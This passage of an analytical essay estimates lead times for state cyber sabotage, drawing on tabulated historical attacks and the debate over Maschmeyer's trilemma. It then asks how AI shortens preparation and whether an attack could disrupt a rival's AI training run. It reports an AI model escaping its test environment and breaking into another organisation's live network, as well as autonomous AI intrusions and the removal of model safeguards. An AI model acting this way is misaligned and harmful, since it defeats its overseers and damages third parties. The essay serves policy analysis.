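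The two men disagree less about sabotage than Neslony's title implies. Neslony cites Stuxnet and the attacks on Ukraine's power grid as operations that take months or years to develop, and he does not propose to do them in 30 minutes. He also doubts the value of footholds gained in advance, which he calls fragile and often unusable when needed, and would rather start from whatever is available at the time. That approach suits a commander who will accept any help that arrives within the half hour, but it is much less suitable for a government that needs to stop one particular system, because whatever is available may not include a way into it.

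## What lengthens and what shortens preparation

The last five columns of this table show whether each attack met the tests of a precise disruption: it hit the chosen target, had the intended effect, took effect at the intended time, caused a long enough outage and did not spread significantly to others. A question mark means the answer is unknown, and a dash means the test doesn't apply because the attack failed.

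| Operation | Development time | Access time | Effect and duration | Target | Effect | Time | Long enough | Contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast16, from 2005 | ? | ? | False simulation results; duration ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | Probably |
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | Five to six years | Two years; five to seven months for the 2009 version | About 1,000 centrifuges broken; delay disputed | Yes | Probably | ? | Disputed | No |
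| Shamoon, 2012 | ? | Perhaps weeks to three months | 30,000 computers wiped; 13 days to five months | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Election commission, May 2014 | Two to three months | Up to three months | Computers disabled; up to 20 hours | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sony Pictures, November 2014 | ? | A little over two months | About half of PCs and servers wiped; over two months | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes |
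| TV5Monde, April 2015 | ? | 75 days | Channels off the air; repairs took one to two months | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | 19 months, disputed | Probably seven to nine months | 225,000 customers without power; up to six hours | Yes | Yes | ? | Doubtful | Yes |
| Glowing Symphony, November 2016 | Seven months or more | ? | Islamic State media disrupted; partly temporary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
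| Ukrainian grid, December 2016 | 12 or 31 months | About eight months | One substation cut off; 75 minutes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Six months | At least 74 days, at a supplier | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine; data lost for good | Partly | Yes | ? | Yes | No |
| BadRabbit, October 2017 | 12 months, disputed | ? | About 200 targets encrypted; reversible | ? | ? | ? | No | Doubtful |
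| Iranian tanker database, June 2019 | Weeks or months | ? | Database wiped; longer than officials expected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Viasat, February 2022 | Over a year, by estimate | Half a day from first known login | Over 40,000 modems offline; days to months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Ukrtelecom, March 2022 | One month, by estimate | Probably 32 days at most | Most customers offline; about 15 hours | Yes | Partly | ? | Doubtful | Yes |
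| Ukrainian grid, April 2022 | ? | ? | None | Yes | No | – | – | Yes |
| Albanian government, July 2022 | ? | 14 months | Online services down; over a week | Yes | Partly | ? | Yes | Yes |
| Ukrainian grid, October 2022 | ?; two months for the tool | Over three months | Some power cut; duration ? | Yes | Probably | Probably | ? | Yes |
| Kyivstar, December 2023 | Nine months or more | Seven months or more | Mobile network down; eight days | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes |
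| Large Polish plant, December 2025 | ? | Nine months, if one attacker | None on heat or power | Yes | No | – | – | Yes |
| Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025 | ? | At least three weeks | Remote contact lost; duration ? | ? | ? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Smaller Polish plant, December 2025 | At least four weeks | At least 11 days | Turbine stopped; short | Probably not | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Caracas, January 2026 | Months, by estimate | ? | Possible power cuts; minutes | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
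| Iran, February 2026 | Months to years for the whole attack | ? | Communications disrupted; duration ? | Probably | ? | Yes | ? | ? |
| Stryker, March 2026 | ? | ? | Devices wiped; duration ? | ? | Yes | ? | ? | ? |

The attacks on Sony Pictures, TV5Monde, Kyivstar and the Iranian tanker database pass every test that the evidence can settle, although the result for the database relies on American officials' statements about their own operation. In all four, the attackers destroyed data or software. No attack on industrial machinery passes every test. The blackout of December 2015 comes closest, but the power was back within six hours. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016), an American university centre, dates the first break-in to at least six months before that blackout. This fits the table, but the centre drew on the report by E-ISAC and SANS, so its date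 is not independent evidence.

Longer access did not reliably lead to a larger effect. Someone may have spent nine months in the large Polish plant and achieved nothing, while the attackers at the smaller plant stopped a turbine after eleven days.

### Why haste should cost something

Maschmeyer's subversive trilemma is the best-known explanation of these lead times. It starts from the idea that hackers, like spies, work by subversion, which means secretly entering a system that someone else designed and turning it against its owner. Subversion is cheaper than force, but it leaves hackers dependent on equipment they did not build and may not understand.

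Preparation is slow because attackers have to find a flaw in the system, learn how the system works and write code that exploits the flaw. Maschmeyer thinks hackers may need longer than spies, because a spy who gets stuck can blackmail someone or force a door, but a hacker whose code does not work has no way to coerce the computer.

An attack's intensity is how badly it affects each victim and how many victims it affects. To increase either, attackers usually need access to more systems, and each additional system makes detection more likely. A victim that detects them can delete the malware or repair the flaw, which usually ends the operation.

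Attackers control only the parts of a system they have learned about, and the system may react in ways they did not expect. The Morris worm of 1988 was meant to map the early internet harmlessly, but it spread so aggressively that it disrupted much of the network.

According to Maschmeyer, attackers can maximise at most two of speed, severity and control. An attacker in a hurry can pick an easier target and settle for a smaller effect, or attack a difficult one with less knowledge and risk failure, discovery or unintended damage. Achieving an effect that is both severe and controlled takes a long time, during which someone may find the attacker.

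### What five operations can prove

Maschmeyer derived four predictions and tested them on five Russian operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017.

| Prediction | Operations that he counts as support |
|---|---|
| More speed reduces intensity and control | None |
| More intensity reduces speed and control | The blackouts of 2015 and 2016 |
| More control reduces speed and intensity | BadRabbit |
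| Improving any two reduces the remaining one doubly | Election commission, NotPetya |

Maschmeyer's prediction about speed alone is the most relevant to lead times, but he acknowledges that none of his cases tested it. The evidence on haste is indirect and comes from two operations, the election commission attack and NotPetya. In both, the attackers worked quickly towards an ambitious effect and, by his scoring, lacked control.

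Ukraine is a good case for him to study because Russia had so many advantages there that the trade-offs should have been hardest to see. If the trade-offs constrained Sandworm in Ukraine, they should constrain most attackers elsewhere. This argument works only if his scores are sound, and some involve a lot of judgement. He rates severity using the intelligence scholar Loch Johnson's ladder of 38 kinds of covert operation. NotPetya and BadRabbit are on the same rung, but he scores NotPetya as medium and BadRabbit as low, perhaps because BadRabbit's encryption was reversible.

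The figures for speed are even less reliable, because the claims that greater ambition slowed the 2016 blackout and that better control slowed BadRabbit both depend on disputed starting dates.

*Cyber, MacGyver, and the Limits of Covert Power* (Martin, 2024) reviews the book in which Maschmeyer later extended the theory. Martin, who set up Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, largely agrees with Maschmeyer about the limits of hacking. But two of the book's three case studies are phases of Russia's campaign against Ukraine, and the third is the Soviet response to the Prague Spring of 1968. Martin thinks this is too little to support a general theory of subversion, especially as the book does not examine American covert operations in Latin America, which often brought down governments.

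Maschmeyer measures speed by development time, so his trilemma doesn't rule out an attack within hours of an order, like the American attack on the tanker database. He writes that severe, well-controlled operations are so slow that they are "mostly useless in urgent crises", but that follows only if the work begins when the crisis does. A state that has prepared in advance can act quickly as long as its foothold survives. He considers early discovery probable in such long operations, and by his own scoring it happened in three of the five. All three still disrupted their targets, so early discovery is less of an obstacle than his theory implies.

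### Healey's objections

The most detailed critique is Healey's (2022) *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*. Healey, a Columbia University researcher who has twice worked on cyber policy at the White House, calls the trilemma insightful but argues that the same trade-offs occur far beyond subversion. Bomber commanders in the Second World War, for example, had to balance speed, scale and control. If so, finding these trade-offs in cyber operations does not show that subversion causes them.

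Maschmeyer (2022) replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that a bomb has the same destructive power whatever it hits and whether or not the victim expects it, while a hacker's weapon works only while the hacker controls part of the victim's system. This difference affects lead times because an air force can build and test its bombs before anyone chooses a target, but hackers must do at least some of their work afterwards. Montgomery's estimate for Caracas fits this, with months to prepare the cyber targets but days for the bombs.

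Healey also wants to add secrecy as a fourth variable. He contrasts the Russian spies who hid carefully while exploiting software from the company SolarWinds with the Chinese group Hafnium, which broke into more than 30,000 email servers and made little effort to hide. In his view, Hafnium gave up secrecy for speed. Maschmeyer answers that secrecy is a precondition, because an attacker discovered too early achieves nothing. He adds that Hafnium started small and expanded only after a security firm exposed it, and that both operations were espionage, which his theory does not cover.

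Attackers generally have to stay hidden until they cause the effect, but they can choose whether to hide afterwards. Continued secrecy takes extra time, and a state in a hurry can do without it. Stuxnet's developers wanted Iran to keep blaming ordinary breakdowns, so they built in long waits. The attackers at the smaller Polish plant locked the staff out of the controllers, which made the sabotage harder to mistake for a fault.

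Another objection, made by Healey, is that operations that reach many victims through one break-in can be far more useful than the single attacks researchers usually count. Maschmeyer replies that a larger scale brings a greater risk of losing control, as happened with NotPetya. But the SolarWinds intruders gained access to 18,000 organisations and exploited just over a hundred of them. The hackers behind NotPetya could also have chosen their victims, because the backdoor in the accounting software that delivered it identified each customer. Attackers with wide access can therefore limit the damage to a few chosen victims, although sabotaging those victims is harder than spying on them.

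Healey argues that states may have held back, and that a government fighting for survival might accept more risk. Maschmeyer says that wanting a larger effect does not make it easier to achieve, which is true of the technical work. But a government that cares less about spread or discovery can skip some of that work, so higher stakes could shorten preparation while making the operation less precise.

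### Three hard cases

Three of the operations in the table seem to have been fast without the trade-off the trilemma predicts. The October 2022 attack on Ukrainian substations is weaker evidence against the trilemma than it first appears, because nobody can measure the attack's effect, so it does not show that attackers can combine speed with intensity.

Maschmeyer scores the Ukrtelecom attack as fast, intense and controlled, which would make it an exception to the trade-off he describes among the three. It is not an exception if the company's own shutdown and quick recovery lower its intensity score.

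The attack on the smaller Polish plant is the best test of the three because investigators confirmed that it stopped machinery. CERT Polska blames one failed step on incomplete reconnaissance, the kind of mistake hurried attackers should make if the trilemma is correct. This is the clearest known example of haste reducing an effect. However, the plant had good backups, so another month of preparation might not have prolonged the outage.

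Other evidence from the war in Ukraine also suggests that rushed operations are less effective. Maschmeyer counts over 20 Russian wipers since the invasion, most of which took a few weeks at most to prepare. None spread out of control, and few did much harm. Martin says the book also describes how the attackers behind the first two blackouts tried to repeat them in a short time during the war and failed. Ukraine's defences had also improved, which may partly explain these failures.

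### Can the trilemma be refuted?

Maschmeyer now says that the trade-offs hold "under a given set of circumstances", such as a group's level of skill. The original article had a similar condition, that everything else stays equal. This is reasonable in principle, because a more skilled group could become faster, stronger and more precise than before and still have to give up one of these for another in any particular operation.

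A weakness of Maschmeyer's theory is that he uses special circumstances to explain exceptions after they occur. In 2021, he wrote that an operation scoring high on all three variables would support the rival view that hacking has transformed conflict. He scored the Ukrtelecom operation high on all three, but kept the theory because he regards the captured login as a special circumstance.

He has also treated learning inconsistently. In 2021, he said that Sandworm had still not overcome the trilemma after seven years in which to improve, and he counted this in the theory's favour. When Sandworm became much faster in 2022, he attributed this to learning and said it did not refute the theory. But if the earlier failure to improve supports the theory, the later improvement should count at least somewhat against it.

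Researchers could test the trilemma by giving equally skilled teams the same practice network, with one month for some teams and six for others. If the hurried teams did just as well, that would count against the trilemma. The closest real comparison is between the Russian wipers of early 2022 and the Viasat attack. The same government prepared all of them for the same war, and the Viasat attack, which reportedly took the longest to prepare, had the largest effect. But no published evidence supports the estimate that it took more than a year.

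The trilemma therefore plausibly describes what attackers give up when they hurry, but it predicts poorly how long an operation will take. It can't be used to estimate how much time a stolen password saves or an isolated network adds, and these circumstances explain most of the differences in the table.

### What causes delay

**An unfamiliar physical process** lengthens preparation because attackers who want to control machinery have to learn what each command will do in that particular plant. Dark Reading's *Lessons From The Ukraine Electric Grid Hack* describes the 2015 attackers spending six months working out how to cut the power. The delay depends on the effect the attackers want. At the smaller Polish plant, they only needed the controllers to stop, so they could skip most of this work. Complicated systems without heavy machinery can also take time to learn, as the TV5Monde attack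 shows.

**Isolation from the internet** slowed Stuxnet's delivery and kept its developers from correcting it on the way. But a network that is off the internet can still be connected to other networks. At the smaller Polish plant, CERT Polska found that the attackers had come through a private network that everyone had trusted. It ruled out investigators' first suspicion, that someone had accidentally exposed the plant's controller to the internet.

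Secrecy lengthens preparation because careful intruders work slowly. According to CERT Polska, the early intruder at the large Polish plant spread the activity out over time and worked mostly in business hours, possibly to blend in with the staff, though these may simply have been the intruder's own working hours. Hiding the sabotage itself takes even longer, as it did for Stuxnet.

**Testing.** Attackers can skip testing, but their attack may achieve less as a result. If Dragos is right about Sandworm's plan in 2016, a mistake that a trial would probably have caught prevented most of the effect the group wanted. The attack on the Polish farms had a similar weakness. CERT Polska found that when the attack failed on one device, it did not continue to the remaining devices in that part of the network. The attackers might have noticed this in a proper rehearsal.

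Approval for Operation Glowing Symphony took roughly eight weeks. Approval for the US cyberattack on Iran in June 2019 took less than a day, because the president was choosing a plan that already existed. No comparable approval times are known for Russia or Iran.

Sandworm apparently paused to wait for a better moment before causing the blackout of October 2022, and the Iranian hackers in Albanian networks spent most of their time there spying. A government in a hurry could skip these delays and lose only the better timing or the intelligence.

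### What causes speed

Attacks are most often fast because the attacker has already worked on the same equipment or already has access. Sandworm in October 2022 and, almost certainly, the United States in June 2019 had done part of the work earlier, which made their preparation look shorter than it was. A state without this experience or access would have to add the time for that work to its estimate.

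Weak security, by contrast, eliminates work. At the Polish farms, the attackers got into and damaged the computers that displayed a substation's status where these still had the installer's default password. Where someone had changed the password, CERT Polska found failed attempts to guess it and no damage. The attackers, the date and the tools were the same, so the password very probably made the difference. But an attacker cannot rely on finding such a weakness at one particular target.

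An insider also saves work, mainly where there is no way in from the internet.

Attackers also need less time when they do not care which victims they damage or how far the damage spreads. NotPetya's developers did not have to limit where it spread, so they could leave out safeguards. The attackers in Poland apparently took whichever plant they found, and attackers who will accept any victim can look for a badly defended one. A government that needs a precise disruption cannot take either shortcut.

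### What money and staff can buy

Money helps most before the break-in, when a rich state can buy the same controllers as the victim, hire engineers who know them and develop several tools at once. It can also keep footholds in many foreign networks, which improves the odds that at least one will work when needed.

States can also buy ready-made tools. Neslony points to Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli firm NSO Group, as proof that ordinary operators can use powerful tools if someone packages them well. Ready-made tools are less promising for sabotage. Phones of the same model are nearly identical, but engineers configure each power plant differently, so someone would still have to adapt the tool to the plant.

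According to Neslony, people who can do this are scarce even at Cyber Command. A government can't train more of them within a few months, however much it spends, so one in a hurry would have to take them off other work.

Extra people also help less once attackers are inside a network, because many steps have to happen in order. Attackers cannot study a control system before they find it, and they cannot finish adapting a tool until they know what equipment it has to affect. In 2015 Sandworm could have assigned a separate team to each of the three power companies, but three teams inside one company would not have finished three times as fast. They would also have left more traces for defenders to find.

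Some delays are outside the attackers' control. They may have to wait for an employee to open a deceptive email or for a software supplier to release its next update. At Natanz, the attackers had to wait for the centrifuges to settle into steady operation, which more money could not have sped up.

Money can pay for more attempts, which shortens the time needed to get into any one of many targets much more than the time needed to get into a specific one. A state that wants to damage an energy company, but doesn't mind which, can try a hundred of them and will probably get into a few quickly. If it has chosen one company, it has a limited number of employees, servers and suppliers to try, and a failed attempt may alert the company.

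The cases suggest roughly how long a well-funded state would need to break in and cause disruption. An ordinary office network with weak security would realistically take two or three months, though it could take only a few weeks. Machinery that the state's hackers already know how to operate would probably take several months. An unfamiliar plant with no outside connection could easily take more than a year, because the state would first have to find a person or supplier who could carry the attack inside.

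## Whether AI shortens preparation

Those estimates come from operations carried out mostly by hand. The latest of these operations, the attack on Stryker, took place in March 2026. In April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that a model had completed its simulated attack on a small company's network for the first time. By December, two newer models had broken into a better-protected network without human help. A state using such models might need less time than past operations suggest, but only at the stages where the models help.

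### Finding flaws

AI models are finding many software flaws. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, reported in early 2026 that the model had found over 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Many had survived decades of expert review.

Test scores can exaggerate this ability. GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of attacking known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the test gives the model the flaws and their fixes, so it does not measure whether the model could find the flaws itself. OpenAI also warned that the model might have seen some of them before. The model scored 39 percent on a version of the test built from flaws from the previous three months, according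 to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model could consistently identify and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

Finding new flaws faster would have saved little time in many of the operations described so far, because the attackers got in through default passwords or flaws that were already public. New flaws matter more against a victim that has changed its default passwords and patched known flaws.

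### From disclosure to exploitation

Once a software maker discloses a flaw, attackers try to exploit it before customers install the patch. The Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by security researchers, measures the average time from disclosure to the first observed attack. The Cipher Brief reports that this average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projected that it would fall below an hour before the end of 2026.

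AI cannot explain the whole decline, because much of it came before models could do this work alone. The average is also based on the first time anyone exploited a flaw, against any target. A government with one chosen target must wait for a flaw in a product the target uses, unless its own hackers find one.

Faster exploitation makes less difference against victims who are slow to patch than one would expect from the figures. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), even state-linked hackers often use flaws that have a patch the victim has not installed. An attacker who has months to exploit a flaw gains little from being able to do it in a day. Victims who patch within a week are more affected, because they used to be fairly safe from newly disclosed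 flaws and no longer are.

### Getting in and moving through a network

AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that begins after the attacker has gained access. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the full attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

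AISI then built Zero Energy, which imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security, and AISI did not deliberately leave a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

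The test only partly resembled a real operation. Nobody was watching the network for intruders, and it was smaller than most companies' networks. A setup mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, as if they already had a foothold, though they had no passwords. The five hours therefore cover moving through a network but not getting into it, and the models did not have to disrupt anything at the end. Thesis9 notes that some coverage compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, which does not indicate how long human hackers would need.

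The TV5Monde attack gives a rough idea of how much time such speed might save. After finding a useful way in, the attackers took five days to get an administrator account. Cutting that to five hours would have reduced the access time from 75 days to about 70. They spent much of the remaining time searching internal documents for passwords and learning how the station worked. A language model would probably have read those documents much faster, so the total saving could have been several weeks.

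AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally make OpenAI's models refuse such work. Attackers can avoid safeguards by using open models, which anyone can download and modify. In its 2025 evaluations, AISI found that open models were six to ten months behind the best models at cyber tasks. It later measured a smaller gap, though that comparison included no frontier models released after February 2026. A state without access to the best models may therefore have to wait only months for similar abilities.

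### Real intrusions

Real attacks with AI agents have been fast too. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal who used a team of agents to steal logins. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Alexander Martin, 2026). The agency says the attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses, but that an agent can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

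States also use these agents. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported the first large espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI, according to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). LLM Pentest Papers, a site that summarises research, describes the campaign as state-backed. Tom's Hardware reports that an Israeli security firm later blamed hackers with suspected links to China for an autonomous attack on Taiwan's government. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, a tool that lets AI agents carry out attacks.

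Espionage and sabotage begin in much the same way, so AI agents that speed up espionage should also speed up the first half of a disruptive operation. But no investigator has publicly shown that AI made any of the disruptive state operations in the table faster. In the nearest case, CERT Polska attributes most of the script used against the Polish manufacturer to a language model. Using the model may have saved some programming work, but there is no evidence that the campaign would have taken longer without it.

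Martin reports that the NCSC considers it "highly likely" that criminals or others will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028, and expects Russia and China to be using AI routinely in their operations by then.

### Understanding machinery and testing the attack

The evidence about industrial systems is thinner. AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The later version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. This range also had no defenders.

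An attacker used Claude against a Mexican water utility during a campaign from December 2025 to February 2026. Dragos, which investigated the attack, found that Claude helped build a set of tools in hours that would otherwise have taken days or weeks, according to SecurityWeek. Claude also identified software for supervising industrial equipment without being asked to look for it. A Dragos analyst told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that the model had "rapidly interpreted an unfamiliar environment" without prior knowledge of industrial systems.

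This suggests that AI can help an attacker find and identify the right machine. It is weaker evidence that AI can work out how to make a plant fail in a chosen way, since Cybersecurity Dive describes only an attempted takeover. The attacker also directed Claude step by step. According to Claw Times, Dragos said that attackers could not yet use AI to carry out industrial attacks on its own, and the firm found no link to a known state group.

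The largest reported saving comes from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory that used Claude to recreate attacks on a model water treatment plant. Anthropic reports that PNNL estimated this took three hours instead of several weeks. According to PNNL (2026), the attack had more than 100 steps, and when one failed, the system wrote its own correction.

But the researchers already had the plant, so they could try an attack, watch what happened and try again. A state cannot safely do that inside a victim's network. Stuxnet's developers had to find out what equipment Natanz used and probably had to build a copy before they could test anything. AI could have shortened the programming between tests, but it could not have supplied the centrifuges. A state that already owns the right equipment gains much more from these tools than one that still has to identify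 and buy it.

### Secrecy and approval

AI agents tend to be easy to notice. The NCSC calls their activity noisy, although it warns that future tools may be stealthier. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that, according to Google's researchers, the attack traded stealth for speed. In Irregular's tests of how well models evade detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent, barely better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 51 percent.

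Noise matters less if the attack is over before anyone responds. An intruder who needs five hours instead of five months may only have to stay undetected overnight. Even five hours would have been too long against Ukrtelecom, whose defenders noticed the attack within 15 minutes. But a noisy AI agent might also have gone unnoticed at the smaller Polish plant, where nobody reacted to a week of scans.

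Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, argue that the limits on speed, intensity and control come from the people who conduct cyber operations, and that AI can remove those limits. This would undermine Maschmeyer's subversive trilemma. Some of the limits do come from people, such as how fast a team can write tools, but others come from the need to obtain equipment for testing and the risk that a victim's system reacts unexpectedly. Trading stealth for speed also looks much like what Maschmeyer would predict.

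They call a weapon fast if it is mature and "pre-positioned" enough to work soon after leaders decide to use it. That definition concerns the time from order to effect, whereas Maschmeyer's claim concerns development time, so a weapon that met it would not refute him.

Approval is designed to depend on people. The Cipher Brief's article argues that AI can nearly eliminate the time spent gathering and interpreting information but cannot speed up a human decision, and that rivals may leave humans out of the decision. Officials spent most of the eight weeks before Operation Glowing Symphony resolving objections from other agencies. AI might have drafted the legal and intelligence assessments faster, but it could not have settled whether to attack servers in allied countries.

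AI could even make approval take longer. In July 2026 a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network, according to Booz Allen. A leader who fears collateral damage has reason to ask for more checks before releasing such an agent inside a foreign power grid.

### Defenders with the same models

Defenders are using AI to find and repair flaws in their own systems. The British government planned a four-week trial, Project DROMOS, and then extended it to live government systems, where it found "hundreds of potential security issues". In a separate two-week exercise, AISI found a mistake in its research platform's cloud settings that let an attacker impersonate other users. The developers of Linux, an operating system that many servers run, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in October 2026.

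When defenders use AI to repair a vulnerability, they may close off access that a state was keeping for a crisis. The state may not find out until it tries to use that access, and would then have to start again. AI-assisted defence could therefore lengthen the time between an order and its effect from hours to weeks or months.

Repairing a flaw, however, does not remove an intruder who has already stolen a password or created an account. Repairs also help only if the victim installs them, and the Ukrainian company attacked in October 2022 was still running very old software. Attackers can also learn from a published repair where the flaw was.

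Officials at the NCSC expect attackers to gain more from AI than defenders at first. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the agency, said in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. In its annual review, the agency nevertheless expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders, who own their networks and can change them. Chismon and the agency could both be right, since he was describing the short term and the agency says the advantage will require investment.

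### Which of the four times AI has cut

| Time | Probable effect of AI so far | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Development time | Shorter, because models find flaws and write tools quickly | Obtaining equipment, testing, approval |
| Access time | Shorter on weakly defended office networks | Staying hidden where someone is watching; reaching isolated networks |
| Final-stage time | Shorter for wiping computers; uncertain for machinery | Learning how a particular plant behaves |
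| Order time | Little change where access and tools are ready; shorter where work starts with the order | The political decision; replacing lost access |

The earlier estimate most likely to be out of date is the two or three months for a weakly defended office network. A state with the best AI models could plausibly prepare an attack on one in days or a few weeks. The estimate of several months for familiar machinery may also be too long if the state already has the equipment to test on. More than a year is still a reasonable estimate for an unfamiliar plant with no outside connection.

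## Whether an attack could land before a training run ends

A state that wants to interrupt a rival's training run has to act before the run ends, because after that the model exists and its owner can copy it. Whether the state can act in time depends on how long the run lasts and how much of the preparation it has already done.

### How long runs last

Large training runs in 2024 often took up to about 90 days, as the one for Meta's Llama 3 did. For newer models, the best public guide is a trend measured by Epoch AI, a research group. Across 38 language models from 2020 onwards, each among the five largest of its time by computation, training time grew about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, runs that took 90 days in mid-2024 would take nearly seven months by late 2026. Actual runs may be shorter, because developers can use more chips to finish sooner.

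Epoch AI expects the growth to stop in about 2027, because it calculates that runs longer than about nine months do not pay. The argument comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline. It can start now and train for longer, or wait and buy better chips. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows exponentially at a rate g, a run that starts at time S and ends at the deadline T performs an amount of computation proportional to

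e^(gS) × (T − S).

Waiting raises the first factor and lowers the second. Their product is largest when the run's length, T − S, equals 1/g, so the best length depends only on g, the speed of progress. Sevilla and colleagues put g at 0.281 a year when counting only progress in chips, which gives a run of about 3.6 years.

Progress in training methods considerably shortens the longest training run worth doing, because a developer more or less fixes its method when the run starts. A company that trained for longer would lose to a competitor that started later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI now estimates that methods improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold, which correspond to exponential rates of about 1.10 and 0.30 a year. The longest worthwhile run is one divided by the sum of these rates, 1.40, which gives 0.71 of a year, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty in the inputs gives a range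 of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Past runs fit this theory poorly. If developers timed their runs to get the best hardware, they would be expected to use recent chips, but the average chip across 95 runs was about two and a half years out of date. New chips come out only every year or two, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually gains a developer nothing. Developers seem instead to weigh how much a model is still improving against the customers and attention they lose by releasing it late. The longest of the 95 runs lasted six months, so the evidence supports the theory's upper limit better than its account of how developers decide. Nine months is a plausible maximum, and many runs are likely to be shorter.

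### What counts as the run

Developers first pretrain a model to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. They then shape its behaviour in post-training, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) count both stages as part of the final run and assume that reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, so the same amount of computation takes longer.

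A long reinforcement learning stage gives an attacker more time, but an attack during that stage achieves less. Stopping the reinforcement learning would still leave the developer with a finished pretrained model, unless the attacker also destroyed the stored copies.

### The timing condition

An attack lands in time if

days to detect the run + days to decide + lead time < length of the run.

The lead time in this condition is the order time, which for a state with no access and no tools equals its development time.

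If a foreign government detects a 100-day training run on day 30 and spends 14 days deciding whether to attack, 56 days of the run remain. A 270-day run, close to the nine-month limit, would leave 226. The detection date and decision time are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to both. If the decision took eight weeks, roughly as long as the approval of Operation Glowing Symphony, the shorter run would leave only 14 days and the longer one 184.

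Detecting a training run may take no time if the developer announces its schedule. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November 2026 announcement by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model "from November to January". Any government that read the announcement knew at least a month in advance roughly when the run would start.

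The table compares documented times with the two windows.

| Operation | Documented time | Fits 56 days | Fits 226 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrtelecom, 2022 | Development: one month, by estimate | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller Polish plant, 2025 | Development: at least four weeks | Possibly | Probably |
| Election commission, 2014 | Development: two to three months | No | Yes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Development: six months | No | Yes |
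| Kyivstar, 2023 | Development: nine months or more | No | No |
| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | Development: 12 or 31 months | No | No |
| Viasat, 2022 | Development: over a year, by estimate | No | No |
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | Development: five to six years | No | No |
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | Access: a little over two months | No | Yes |
| TV5Monde, 2015 | Access: 75 days | No | Yes |
| Ukrainian grid, October 2022 | Access: over three months | No | Probably |
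| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Access: probably seven to nine months | No | Doubtful |
| Glowing Symphony, 2016 | Order: a day to a week after authorisation | Yes | Yes |
| Iranian tanker database, 2019 | Order: hours | Yes | Yes |
| Stryker, 2026 | Order: at most 11 days, if the war prompted it | Yes | Yes |

The rows for access time understate how long an attacker needs, because they leave out work done before the break-in. Of the development times, only the one for the Ukrtelecom attack clearly fits within the 56 days, and Russia apparently gained access in that case by occupying the place where an employee worked. The figure for the Polish plant is a minimum, and the attackers probably targeted whichever plant they found.

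Some of the attacks that took longer than the short window might have fit within it if the attackers had hurried. At TV5Monde, the hackers finished collecting passwords 47 days after they returned using a contractor's account, and struck two weeks later. AI tools could now shorten that kind of work further. The 226-day window is long enough for most attacks on office networks but would have been too short for most of the attacks on machinery.

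### Access held beforehand

In the 100-day example, a state with a foothold in the right system and a working tool could strike on about day 45, eight weeks before the run ends. It could miss the run's first three months and still act before the end if its leaders had already decided to attack.

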